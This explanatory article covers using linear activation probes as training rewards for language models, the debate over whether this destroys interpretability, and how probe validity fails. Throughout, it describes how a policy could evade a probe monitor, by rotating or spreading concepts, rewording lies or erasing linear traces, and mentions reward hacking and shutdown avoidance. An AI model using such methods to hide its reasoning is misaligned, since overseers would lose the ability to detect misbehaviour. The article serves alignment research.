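# Can a policy reshape its own activations to fool a probe that supplies its reward?

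## How a probe on a model's activations becomes its reward

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as dishonesty or toxicity, from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers first used probes to study and monitor networks. Several groups have since used the probe's score in training, giving a language model a higher reward when the probe detects less of an unwanted property. They disagree about whether this is wise, because when the score falls, the model may have stopped the behaviour, or its activations may have changed so that the probe no longer detects it.

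### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a model with eight billion parameters, the list typically has about four thousand entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the vector, one that draws in information from earlier tokens and one that works on the token's vector alone. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into the probabilities it uses to pick the next token. All the intermediate numbers are activations, but in work on probes the word usually means the residual-stream vector, written h, at one chosen layer.

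A linear probe turns h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), the probability that the property is present given the activations h. The weights w have one entry for each entry of h, and w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The bias b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression fits w and b to examples with a label y, which is 1 where the property is present and 0 where it is absent. It minimises the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a loss that grows steeply when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

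Most of the work in building a probe goes into the labelled examples. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the small open model Gemma-3-1B reply to toxic internet comments, averaged its activations over the tokens of each reply, and used a separate text classifier to label the replies as toxic or harmless. Each probe needed 500 labelled replies. They fitted probes at every layer and kept layer 20, where toxic and harmless replies were easiest to separate.

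A lower score from a dishonesty probe does not establish that the model has become more honest. Suppose a probe has w = (1, −1) and b = 0, and the model's activation h on some question was (2, 1) before training and is (1, 2) afterwards. The weighted sum falls from 1 to −1, so the score falls from σ(1) ≈ 0.73 to σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The model may now answer honestly, or it may tell the same lie with a different activation. This probe responds only to the difference between the two entries, so (5, 6) and (−3, −2) also score 0.27. When activations have four thousand entries, a single probe still responds only to movement along one direction, so any change at right angles to that direction leaves the score the same.

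The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two dishonest answers score 0.9 and 0.6 while two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the dishonest answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering the probe's bias b by 3 would bring all four scores below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of the answers, but the AUROC would still be 0.75.

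Probes can reach a high AUROC with little data. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes detectors for models that researchers trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. The detectors were built from little more than a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no, and their AUROC was above 0.99.

### Why train on a probe at all

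Ordinary training rewards a model based on its text, which barely reveals some properties. Honesty is the standard example, and Wehner and Fritz use it to motivate their work because a reader often cannot tell whether the model that wrote an answer represents it as false. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a 2026 study of harmfulness and dishonesty probes, adds that more capable models may learn to produce responses that merely look right to whoever grades them. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) raises the related question of whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it had worked out that someone was testing it, when its text could be identical in either case.

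The other motive for using a probe as a reward is cost. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to correct its own factual errors. Checking each correction properly took a larger model with web search, so they trained probes to imitate the larger model's judgments. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost roughly $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with the larger model.

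The case for using a probe is much weaker when the fault is plain in the output. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a probe that detected cheating with near-perfect AUROC, but the model had cheated by copying a value out of the prompt, which a simple text search would have caught.

A probe could help most when the output reveals little about the property being trained, but that is also when experimenters have the most trouble checking whether training worked. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity knowing that a text classifier already judges it well, and they present their results as a proof of concept. Such results apply to honesty only if honesty and toxicity behave alike under training.

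### The probe score as part of a reward

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. The policy samples a completion y for a prompt x, and a reward function gives the completion a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward completions more probable and low-reward ones less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that for language models the score usually covers the whole response. The score therefore indicates that one answer was better than another, but not which words made the difference.

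A probe for an unwanted property enters as a deduction:

R(x, y) = task reward − λ · probe score

The weight λ sets how much the probe's score counts. If two completions both solve the task and earn 1, λ is 0.5, and the probe scores are 0.73 and 0.27, the total rewards are about 0.64 and 0.87. Training then favours the completion with the lower probe score, whatever the reason it is lower. For a property the designers want, such as correctness, the probe's score is added instead of subtracted. Prasad and colleagues instead multiply the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so a correction must do reasonably well on all three.

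Most such training also carries a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy π away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise becomes

average R − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over completions that the policy samples. Implementations often compute this difference token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4, the difference is log 4, about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.14. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from producing text that exploits errors in the reward.

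The KL penalty compares only output probabilities, so it does not penalize a change in activations that leaves those probabilities the same, however large the change is. Its effect also depends on the text used to compute it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a fixed pool of ordinary instruction-following exchanges, which keeps the policy close to its old behaviour on everyday tasks and leaves it freer to change on harmful prompts.

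A common kind of reward model is already a probe of sorts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a second language model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Lambert describes the default design as a small linear layer on top of the hidden state at the last token. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as r = w·h, where h comes from the final layer. This is the probe formula without the sigmoid and the shift. The training is also similar to fitting a probe. The standard loss for a chosen and a rejected answer, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), is logistic regression on the difference between two activation vectors, except that the layers below the linear layer normally train too.

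These readouts make plenty of mistakes. Liu and colleagues paired sound answers with flawed ones, many of which matched the sound answers in length and style, and eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of the pairs. Experience with linear-head reward models provides little evidence about a probe on the policy itself, because a reward model's score is computed from its own activations as it processes the policy's text, and training the policy never changes the reward model's layers. A commenter on Nanda's essay nevertheless finds the resemblance somewhat reassuring, since developers have used such reward models for years and interpretability has survived.

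In an early use of a probe against an unwanted trait, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) applied the probe to a reward model's activations rather than the policy's. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* describes how they trained it to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaled so that the deduction varied about three quarters as much as the original reward. Then they had a chat model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the comments more sycophantic under the original reward but less sycophantic with the deduction. The chat model could not adapt to the probe, because they only selected among its samples and did not update its weights.

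### One training cycle

Training that does give the policy that opportunity runs in a loop. Before the loop starts, the researchers fit a first probe on labelled text. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The policy receives a batch of prompts and samples completions with its current weights.
2. The training code runs a network over those completions and records the activations at the chosen layer.
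3. The probe converts the activations into scores, either token by token or as one figure for the whole completion.
4. The training algorithm updates the policy so as to lower the scores, with the KL penalty in force. The probe's weights do not move during this step.
5. The training code passes labelled text through the changed policy, collects fresh activations, and adjusts the probe until it separates the two classes again.

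The next round begins with new completions from the changed policy. Some designs omit the fifth step.

The labelled text in that fifth step need not be new. For harmfulness, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reuses the same 750 harmful and 750 benign completions each time it retrains the probe, so nobody has to label anything during training. Only the activations change, because the policy has changed. Each retraining starts from the probe's previous weights and runs for a set number of steps. The probe therefore learns how the policy now represents these fixed texts, which may differ from what the policy has begun to write.

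### Frozen or refitted, live or copied, number or gradient

A frozen probe keeps its original weights for the whole run, while a refitted probe goes through the fifth step. The argument for refitting is representation drift. Training shifts a network's activations even when no probe is involved, so weights fitted to the original model gradually go out of date. The argument against refitting is that it gives the policy a new detector to get past each time, and Nanda suspects that enough rounds of this would produce a model that no probe can read easily.

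The network in the second step may be the policy itself, so that the probe reads activations that training can change, or a frozen copy of the original model that processes the policy's text. Prasad and colleagues use a frozen copy to make evasion harder, because the policy can then change the score only by writing something different. The copy takes up memory and has to process every completion. If a KL penalty already requires the original model to process the same text, much of that memory and computation is already in use.

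Finally, the score can reach the policy as a plain number or as a direct gradient. A plain number works like any other reward. The algorithm receives a completion's score, such as 0.73, but no information about how the probe produced it. For example, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) adds a correctness probe's score to the reward of a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. With a direct gradient, the algorithm differentiates through the probe to find the change in activations that lowers the score fastest. For a linear probe, that change is a step against w. In the two-number example, a step of −1 times (1, −1) moves h from (2, 1) to (1, 2) and lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.27, without any check of the text. Wehner and Fritz use a direct gradient in one of their methods, which adds λ times the probe's score to the usual next-token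 loss. This is a loss rather than a reward, but it serves the same purpose.

Published studies often differ in more than one of these options, so it is hard to trace a difference in their outcomes to a single choice.

| Design | Probe | Activations it reads | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadatos and Freedman | frozen | a separate reward model's | plain number, used to select among samples |
| Wehner and Fritz, preference method | frozen | the original model's | best and worst of five replies, chosen before training |
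| Wehner and Fritz, loss penalty | frozen | the policy's own | direct gradient |
| Prasad and colleagues | frozen | a frozen copy's | plain number |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | frozen and refitted, compared | the policy's own | direct gradient |

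## The main views on training a policy against a probe

People have debated training a policy against a probe mostly in essays and forum threads. The debate intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools (tools for working out what a network computes internally), announced that it would use them to shape training. Some participants would keep probes out of training altogether. Others would train on some measures of good behaviour and reserve the rest for testing. A third group thinks probe rewards are worth developing. Several people combine parts of these positions.

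### Keep probes out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the basic argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Training a network against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that the detector misses. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." This can happen without the policy intending to hide anything, because training reinforces any change that lowers the detector's score.

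The argument establishes that some of the training pressure pushes the policy toward fooling the detector, but not how much. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about the proportion partly because he assumes, throughout the list, that humanity has to get the first critical attempt right. A detector that fails unnoticed does far more damage if nobody gets a second attempt. He allows that a century of unlimited retries might be enough to solve alignment.

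*The Story So Far*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two easy ways for a network to evade a linear probe. It can rotate the probed concept onto a direction in the activations that the probe ignores, or spread it over many directions so that little of it lies along any one. Training pushes the network to do this if the concept helps the policy complete its tasks, because the rest of the reward reinforces using the concept while the probe penalises the form it detects.

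In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the worry into a rule against what he called the Most Forbidden Technique. If a model produces an output X by a method M, and developers analyse M with a technique T, they may train on X but never on M or T. He argues that developers use T to detect misbehaviour, and that training on it destroys that information where they most need it. The researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and, despite the title, agrees with them completely about ordinary language models.

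*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection. Ordinary capability training keeps producing new bad behaviours, and the interpretability penalty keeps removing the ones it catches. After enough rounds, the bad behaviours that remain are those the technique can't catch. On this account the danger grows with the number of rounds, so developers can learn little about long training against a probe from a short run.

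#### Interpretability as a test set

Machine-learning researchers keep a test set of examples out of training, because a model's score on examples it trained on is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Many opponents of probe rewards want to reserve interpretability for testing alignment in the same way. Developers would train the model by other means and then use probes to audit the result. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, which argues for the research, calls this the strongest concern on the other side.

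Matt MacDermott gave a numerical example of the difference between testing with a detector and training against it, which the April 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. A developer has a list of training recipes, 90 per cent of which produce misaligned models, and an alignment test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. Small changes to a model's weights are enough to get round the test. If the developer tries 100 recipes and discards every model that fails, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones remain, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer adds the test to the loss instead, every model passes and the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10 per cent.

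The 10 per cent figure assumes that training against the test never makes a misaligned model aligned. Suppose instead that it aligns a share q of the 81 misaligned models that would have failed, and teaches the rest to pass while still misaligned. The developer then gets 10 + 81q aligned models out of 100, which is more than 50 per cent if q is above about 0.49.

Under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026), a commenter gives a more general formula for filtering, with a test that never rejects an aligned model. Let p_a be the probability that a new model is aligned and p_c the probability that it is misaligned and the test catches it. A model that survives filtering is aligned with probability

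p_a / (1 − p_c)

Training against the same test produces an aligned model with probability p_a + q·p_c, where q is the fraction of otherwise caught models that the training repairs. This probability is higher exactly when q > p_a / (1 − p_c). Better recipes raise that threshold, which makes training against the test harder to justify. With p_a = 0.5 and p_c = 0.4, the training would have to repair more than 83 per cent of the models that the test would have caught.

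Filtering is expensive, though. Only 18 in 100 models pass in MacDermott's example, so a developer would need between five and six complete training runs, on average, to get one that does. But a pass is still some evidence that the model has been repaired. If the developer trains against the test instead, every model passes, so passing no longer helps distinguish a repaired model from one that merely evades the test.

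#### Who has to show what

Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's essay, argued that internals differ from outputs because they come earlier in the chain of causes. If training on outputs goes wrong, researchers can look further upstream, first at the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and then at the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears from view, the activations may now be hiding it, and researchers have nothing further upstream to check.

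Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until somebody shows that it causes hiding, which he called an inverted burden of proof. He worried that they would adopt a method that seems to cure reward hacking (earning reward by cheating on the task) when nobody has a separate detector that they trust to still work after the training.

Nanda answered that outsiders could easily run the study that shows hiding, and that he would probably assign it to a junior researcher. But he thinks that to condemn a method, critics must show not only that a probe no longer works, but also that the method fails at its purpose or that the probe was important. This standard is hard for critics to meet, since auditors may later need a tool that nobody relies on today.

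*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also describes the stricter view of the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. He objects even to training on a model's visible behaviour, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. He proposes instead to understand the network well enough to write the desired goal into it directly, which is much further from current practice than a probe reward.

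### Train on some measures and hold others back

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo stated the middle position most clearly in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He pointed out that good behaviour during training is only a proxy for what developers care about, good behaviour when the stakes are high. He therefore sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on the chain of thought. But he insists that developers keep at least one held-out test that shows what the model is really thinking, and that they never train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it."

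Read strictly, that last clause rules out a good deal, including training against a probe at one layer and then auditing the model with a probe at the next, because the two probes are too similar. Kokotajlo suggests the chain of thought as the held-out test, though he would prefer several tests. A policy trained against a probe could meet his condition if the reward did not depend on its written reasoning and that reasoning still showed what the policy was doing.

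It is hard to determine how similar two measures are. Training against one may also degrade the other, or both may miss the same misbehaviour even without training against either. Checking for the second kind of overlap before training does not rule out the first. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats similarity as a matter of degree, and gives the example of training against a frozen probe, then fitting a new one for evaluation. The new probe uses the same method as the old one, but the policy never trained against its particular weights.

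Some defenders of this position would rather train on probes than on chain-of-thought monitors, which are classifiers or language models that read the written reasoning. First, they argue that researchers can hold back probes fitted to different data or layers, and can fit new ones after training. If a computation moves from the written reasoning into the activations, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can't catch it. Second, they argue that training on a probe puts a less valuable source of evidence at risk, because people can read a chain of thought but nobody reads raw activations. However, a probe penalty can also change the text, including the text that human auditors depend on.

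The same defenders are more comfortable with training against a probe when the policy has an easy honest way to earn its reward, such as admitting that it doesn't know a fact, and when the algorithm doesn't differentiate through the probe. They also expect developers to check how closely the training probe resembles the measures held out for evaluation. If the policy has no honest way to complete a task, a held-out test may reveal the resulting evasion but won't prevent it.

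*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using detections more selectively, instead of lowering the policy's reward every time a detector fires. When a detector finds misbehaviour, developers could have a language model describe what went wrong at several levels of generality. They would then turn the description into principles and train the policy to follow them. The hope is that the principles also cover versions of the misbehaviour that the detector would miss. The essay also recommends training with varied detectors, on the grounds that a policy will find it harder to evade several at once, though this leaves fewer detectors for the audit.

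One commenter on the essay objected to that trade, arguing that researchers need a held-out measure to tell whether good behaviour is more likely than hidden misbehaviour, so giving it up would be an act of desperation. The essay's author replied that judgement about the training set-up also provides some evidence, and compared the situation to parenting. Parents rarely avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to test how the rest of the upbringing has generalised. The author conceded that the analogy was imperfect. It also does little to help someone decide whether a particular model is hiding something.

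*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a more cautious arrangement, in which a model trained with interpretability techniques is trusted no more than the version from before that training. Evaluators would therefore test the earlier version, and a company that releases the new version would also release the old one on the same terms. This gives evaluators a model that the training hasn't affected, but their audit doesn't cover the model that the training was supposed to improve.

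A plan to keep some measures out of training works only if companies follow it. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that it is easy for developers to accidentally put optimisation pressure on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them. Companies therefore need a reliable record of what went into training.

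### Develop probe rewards as a training method

Nanda disputes the idea that internals need special protection. He argues that all training optimises a proxy for the desired behaviour. Researchers generally accept this for a model's behaviour, object to it for the chain of thought, and pay little attention to internals because they are so inconvenient to use. He sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently and calls the special suspicion of them an isolated demand for rigour. In his view, whether outputs are safe to train on and activations are not is an empirical question that researchers have yet to settle.

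He answers Schoen's point about causes by saying that "held-out detector" covers many different things. If training breaks linear probes, nonlinear ones may still work. If it breaks both, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, may still work. A probe for one concept may fail while a probe for another keeps working. He grants that all of these detectors might be fragile. He also doubts that there is much to protect so far. In February 2026 he wrote that he trusted no lie detectors and that interpretability did not yet matter much in the audits companies published.

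Nanda's most useful argument is that how robust a probe must be depends on whether the policy has other ways to earn reward. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, tends to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. If the policy can do well on a task by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn, but if fooling the probe is the only way to do well, it has to withstand everything that training can find. For example, a modest probe for cheating may be enough when the policy can solve a coding problem honestly with a little more practice. When the problem is beyond the policy's ability, fooling the probe may be the only remaining way to earn reward.

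Nanda does not claim that developers should use the method on their most advanced models, only that researchers should find out what it does. He expects uses unrelated to safety, such as teaching a model to suit a user's language and culture, to do less damage to audits than attempts to train out deception. He also thought early adoption unlikely because changing a large company's training software is difficult. When a commenter asked why adding a probe's score to a reinforcement-learning reward would be hard, Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying. The work would take a few days at most, according to a further reply. Critics object to the research because companies might use the results, and a method that is easy to add would spread sooner.

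#### Goodfire's case, and its interest

Nanda's point about alternatives resembles a principle that Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, calls not fighting backprop. Backprop, short for backpropagation, calculates how each weight should change. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath imagines training a model on arithmetic solutions written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic and also picks up the voice. Deleting the "pirate" direction from each update fails because talking like a pirate still helps the model fit the data, so the model learns to represent the voice another way. McGrath wants methods that select what the model learns from the data, so that training doesn't push the model to work around them.

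McGrath accepts that naively passing a gradient back through a probe teaches the model to fool it. His answer is the frozen-copy design that Prasad and colleagues use. They argue for it partly because they think supervision costs the most for the behaviours that most need improvement. They also think that a model's activations often contain information about its errors that the model does not use. They report that the policy became more truthful and that the probe continued to work on it, and conclude that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations in their set-up.

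In response to the test-set objection, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must take little compute because they run constantly, while an audit before release can use slower, more thorough ones. He admits that the most successful tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, which limits how independent the two sets can be. He is therefore more hopeful about using flexible tools, such as activation oracles, for the audit. He also describes the possible solutions as hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anyone uses them in training a leading model.

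Goodfire has a financial interest in the answer. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode from The Cognitive Revolution, the company announced this research programme along with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion. On *Large Language Models*, a page for prospective customers, Goodfire offers to work with companies that train large models. Commenters under Nanda's essay suspected that the company would eventually sell training methods to the leading AI developers. Nanda thought this would be a bad business, since those developers could reproduce the work themselves, and said that conversations with Goodfire had convinced him it was not the main plan. Nanda is not entirely an outsider to the company's case, since McGrath thanks him in his essay for commenting on it.

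*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) responds to Goodfire with Mowshowitz's argument that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. In one version of this reply, choosing which parts of an update to keep does differ from penalising a probe's score, but it helps only if researchers can identify all the parts, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

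#### When the property is costly to hide

Some participants think the outcome depends on how much the policy relies on the measured feature. Training would probably hide the feature if that didn't hurt the policy's reasoning, but the measure may keep working if hiding the feature would damage abilities the policy needs. A model that avoids being shut down because staying on helps with almost any goal has a strong incentive to keep that tendency, and a linear probe is a weak defence against it. A method that captured the deeper structure of the model's reasoning would be more likely to work, if applied early to a habit the model didn't need.

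Supporters of this argument accept probe rewards in principle but reject most present uses. They ask anyone who trains on a probe to explain why the feature the probe reads should be harder to change than the misbehaviour it detects, and they expect few researchers to have a good answer.

Byrnes defends using interpretability in the training loop, but only for systems modelled on the brain. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity inside its learned model of the world. He suggests this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that triggered it. An ordinary language model lacks this separation, because the same training can change both the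 activations that a probe reads and the behaviour that follows from them.

About a week after publishing the argument, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system has two deceptive plans available, only one of which sets off the probe. The reward will not directly create the plan that evades the probe, but if the system happens to find it, training will make it more common. A plan that only partly evades the probe could also earn a partial reward and improve step by step. The frozen copy used by Prasad and colleagues provides a similar separation, because training never changes the activations that the probe reads. It has the same problem, since the reward will favour any false statement the policy happens to write that the frozen copy scores as true.

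#### Frozen or constantly refitted

People who want this research disagree about whether to refit the probe during training. Nanda prefers to keep the probe frozen because he expects that researchers could still fit a new, working one after training. He doubts they could do that if the probe had been refitted many times. He concedes that refitting would probably make the training itself more effective.

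A commenter answered by separating three outcomes: the policy may improve without shifting its representations, shift them in a way that a refitted probe can follow, or shift them so far that no linear probe works. The commenter argued that Nanda already accepts the risk of the third outcome when he trains against a frozen probe, so he needs a reason to think that risk is much greater after a first shift. If the policy has shifted its representations linearly before, it may do so again. Nanda replied that each round of refitting and training puts more pressure on readability itself, so the risk builds up over the run. His reply addresses the risk over many rounds, but the commenter was comparing the risk at a single step.

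A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed recomputing the probe at every training step instead of refitting it periodically. The training code would keep one set of examples in which the model tells the truth and another in which it lies, and compute the probe from the model's current activations on both. It would also pass the gradient through that computation, so that each update takes into account how changing the activations changes the probe. If all the activations rotated together, the probe would rotate with them and the scores would stay the same. The commenter recognised that the model might still encode the difference between truth and lies in a nonlinear form, but doubted that training would often produce such an encoding. Nanda expects that repeated pressure would eventually produce one.

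### The four disputed questions

The views part on four questions of fact, and a person can be optimistic about one of them and pessimistic about another.

1. **Does the reward reach the activations?** A direct gradient plainly does, and Nanda is less worried about a probe score that enters only as a number. One commenter on his essay expects the opposite. Differentiating through a probe would probably defeat just that probe, the commenter suggested, while reinforcement learning might teach the policy to avoid probes more generally.

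2. **Is gaming the probe easier than improving?** Yudkowsky's argument shows that training rewards both, and MacDermott's example assumes that gaming always wins. Nanda and Goodfire think that improvement can win when the task leaves an easy honest route. Their opponents expect hiding to be the easier course for the misbehaviour that matters most, such as deception that helps the policy earn reward.

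3. **Does refitting keep up with the policy?** Supporters expect a refitted probe to follow the property as its representation moves. It can do so only if the labelled examples still resemble what the policy now does. A probe could separate old examples of lies from old examples of honesty perfectly and miss a new kind of lie.

4. **Does refitting destroy readability?** Even a probe that kept up throughout training might leave behind a policy from which no fresh linear probe could read the property. Nanda thinks enough rounds would do this. Those who favour constant refitting think the policy will usually find it easier to change its behaviour than to scramble a distinction that its own computations use.

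## What it means for a probe to lose its validity, and how to test for it

The disputed questions all concern whether a probe still works after training, but "works" can mean several things. If training against a dishonesty probe lowers a policy's average probe score from 0.73 to 0.27, one or more of four changes could be responsible.

1. **Better behaviour.** The policy lies less often, and the probe registers this correctly.
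2. **Misleading text.** The policy lies as often as before, but it words its lies so that they no longer set off the probe, even when the original model reads them.
3. **Shifted activations.** The policy still lies, and its activations have moved relative to the probe's weights. The old probe misreads them, but a fresh probe can tell the lies from the honest answers.
4. **No linear trace.** The policy still lies, and no linear probe can pick out the lies from its activations.

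Better behaviour is the only outcome on this list that trainers want. Misleading text and shifted activations both stop the old probe from working, but auditors can usually train a new one if they have labelled examples of what the policy now does. If no linear trace remains in the activations, a new linear probe fails too, and auditors need nonlinear probes or other methods.

Misleading text may be easy to produce, because some probes respond mostly to vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* describes probes for malicious intent whose AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing, when experimenters removed the most telling words. A policy might earn reward from such a probe by changing a few words.

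Ordinary representation drift can also disable a probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for four properties on two open models, froze them, and tested them again after routine updates that used no probe. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, about 43 per cent of the frozen probes had lost at least 0.05 of AUROC. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites several studies in which tools built on a base model kept working on its fine-tuned versions. Across all the updates in Duan's tests, 57 per cent of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, compared with only 8 per cent of the probes for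 refusal.

### Validity, calibration, decodability and use

Validity is the agreement between a probe's score and the true presence of the property in the policy's current outputs, and AUROC is its usual measure. Three other properties are easy to confuse with validity:

- A probe is calibrated at a fixed threshold if the threshold still flags the share of harmless outputs that its designers chose, such as 1 per cent.
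- A property is linearly decodable if some linear probe, not necessarily the old one, can read it from the policy's activations.
- The policy makes causal use of what a probe reads if changing that part of the activations changes what the policy writes.

A probe can lose its calibration while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying models with updated public versions. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Shire and Kim could restore the false-positive rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without new labels.

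A probe can also stay calibrated while losing its ability to rank outputs. If the scores of bad outputs fall until they are distributed like those of harmless outputs, and the harmless scores don't change, the threshold still flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs but now flags only about 1 per cent of bad ones. A developer who checks only the false-positive rate would miss this failure.

This distinction affects what counts as evading a frozen probe. In the frozen-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the scores of harmful and benign completions fell together. The harmful ones eventually crossed to the benign side of the probe's boundary, but the two groups stayed separable. The training loss penalised any score above a fixed mark, so lowering every score satisfied it. If every score fell by the same amount, a new threshold would repair the probe.

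Drift ordinarily leaves a property linearly decodable but makes the old probe invalid. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls this staleness. A probe that reads the policy's live activations can't stay valid after the property stops being linearly decodable, because a valid probe is itself a linear probe that reads the property. A probe that reads a frozen copy can, because the copy may represent the policy's false statements clearly even if the policy's own activations no longer linearly separate them from true ones. The reward then remains valid, but nobody can monitor the policy with a linear probe on its own activations.

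### Why an accurate probe may read something the policy ignores

Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, attributes a probe's ability to decode properties the network doesn't use to the way researchers build probes. They train the network first, then fit the probe to its activations without considering what the network does with them. High accuracy therefore shows only that the activations correlate with the property. Belinkov cites an experiment in which a probe could learn to predict a linguistic property even though it never varied in the network's training data and so could not help with the task.

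*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example of the extreme case. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final activation equal Z. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so it always picks answer 0. A probe on the activation is right every time, even when the model is wrong, yet the model's choice never depends on Z.

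A policy can also use information that a linear probe cannot decode. Suppose the policy's activations are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it lies and (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when it is honest. Later layers can compute whether the two signs differ and act on the result, but no weighted sum of the two entries ranks a lie above an honest answer more than half the time. Both groups average to (0, 0), and a fitted linear probe fails when the group averages are equal.

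Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on the open model Gemma-2-9B after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recognisable parts. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top hundred features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing features on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features on only the probe's list changed it on 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it on 1 per cent.

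Much of a probe's score may therefore come from activity that the policy can change during training with little effect on its behaviour. The evidence covers only one probe on one model, though. Features can also influence the answer without tracking honesty, and removing the shared features mostly pushed answers from "true" to "false", regardless of the facts.

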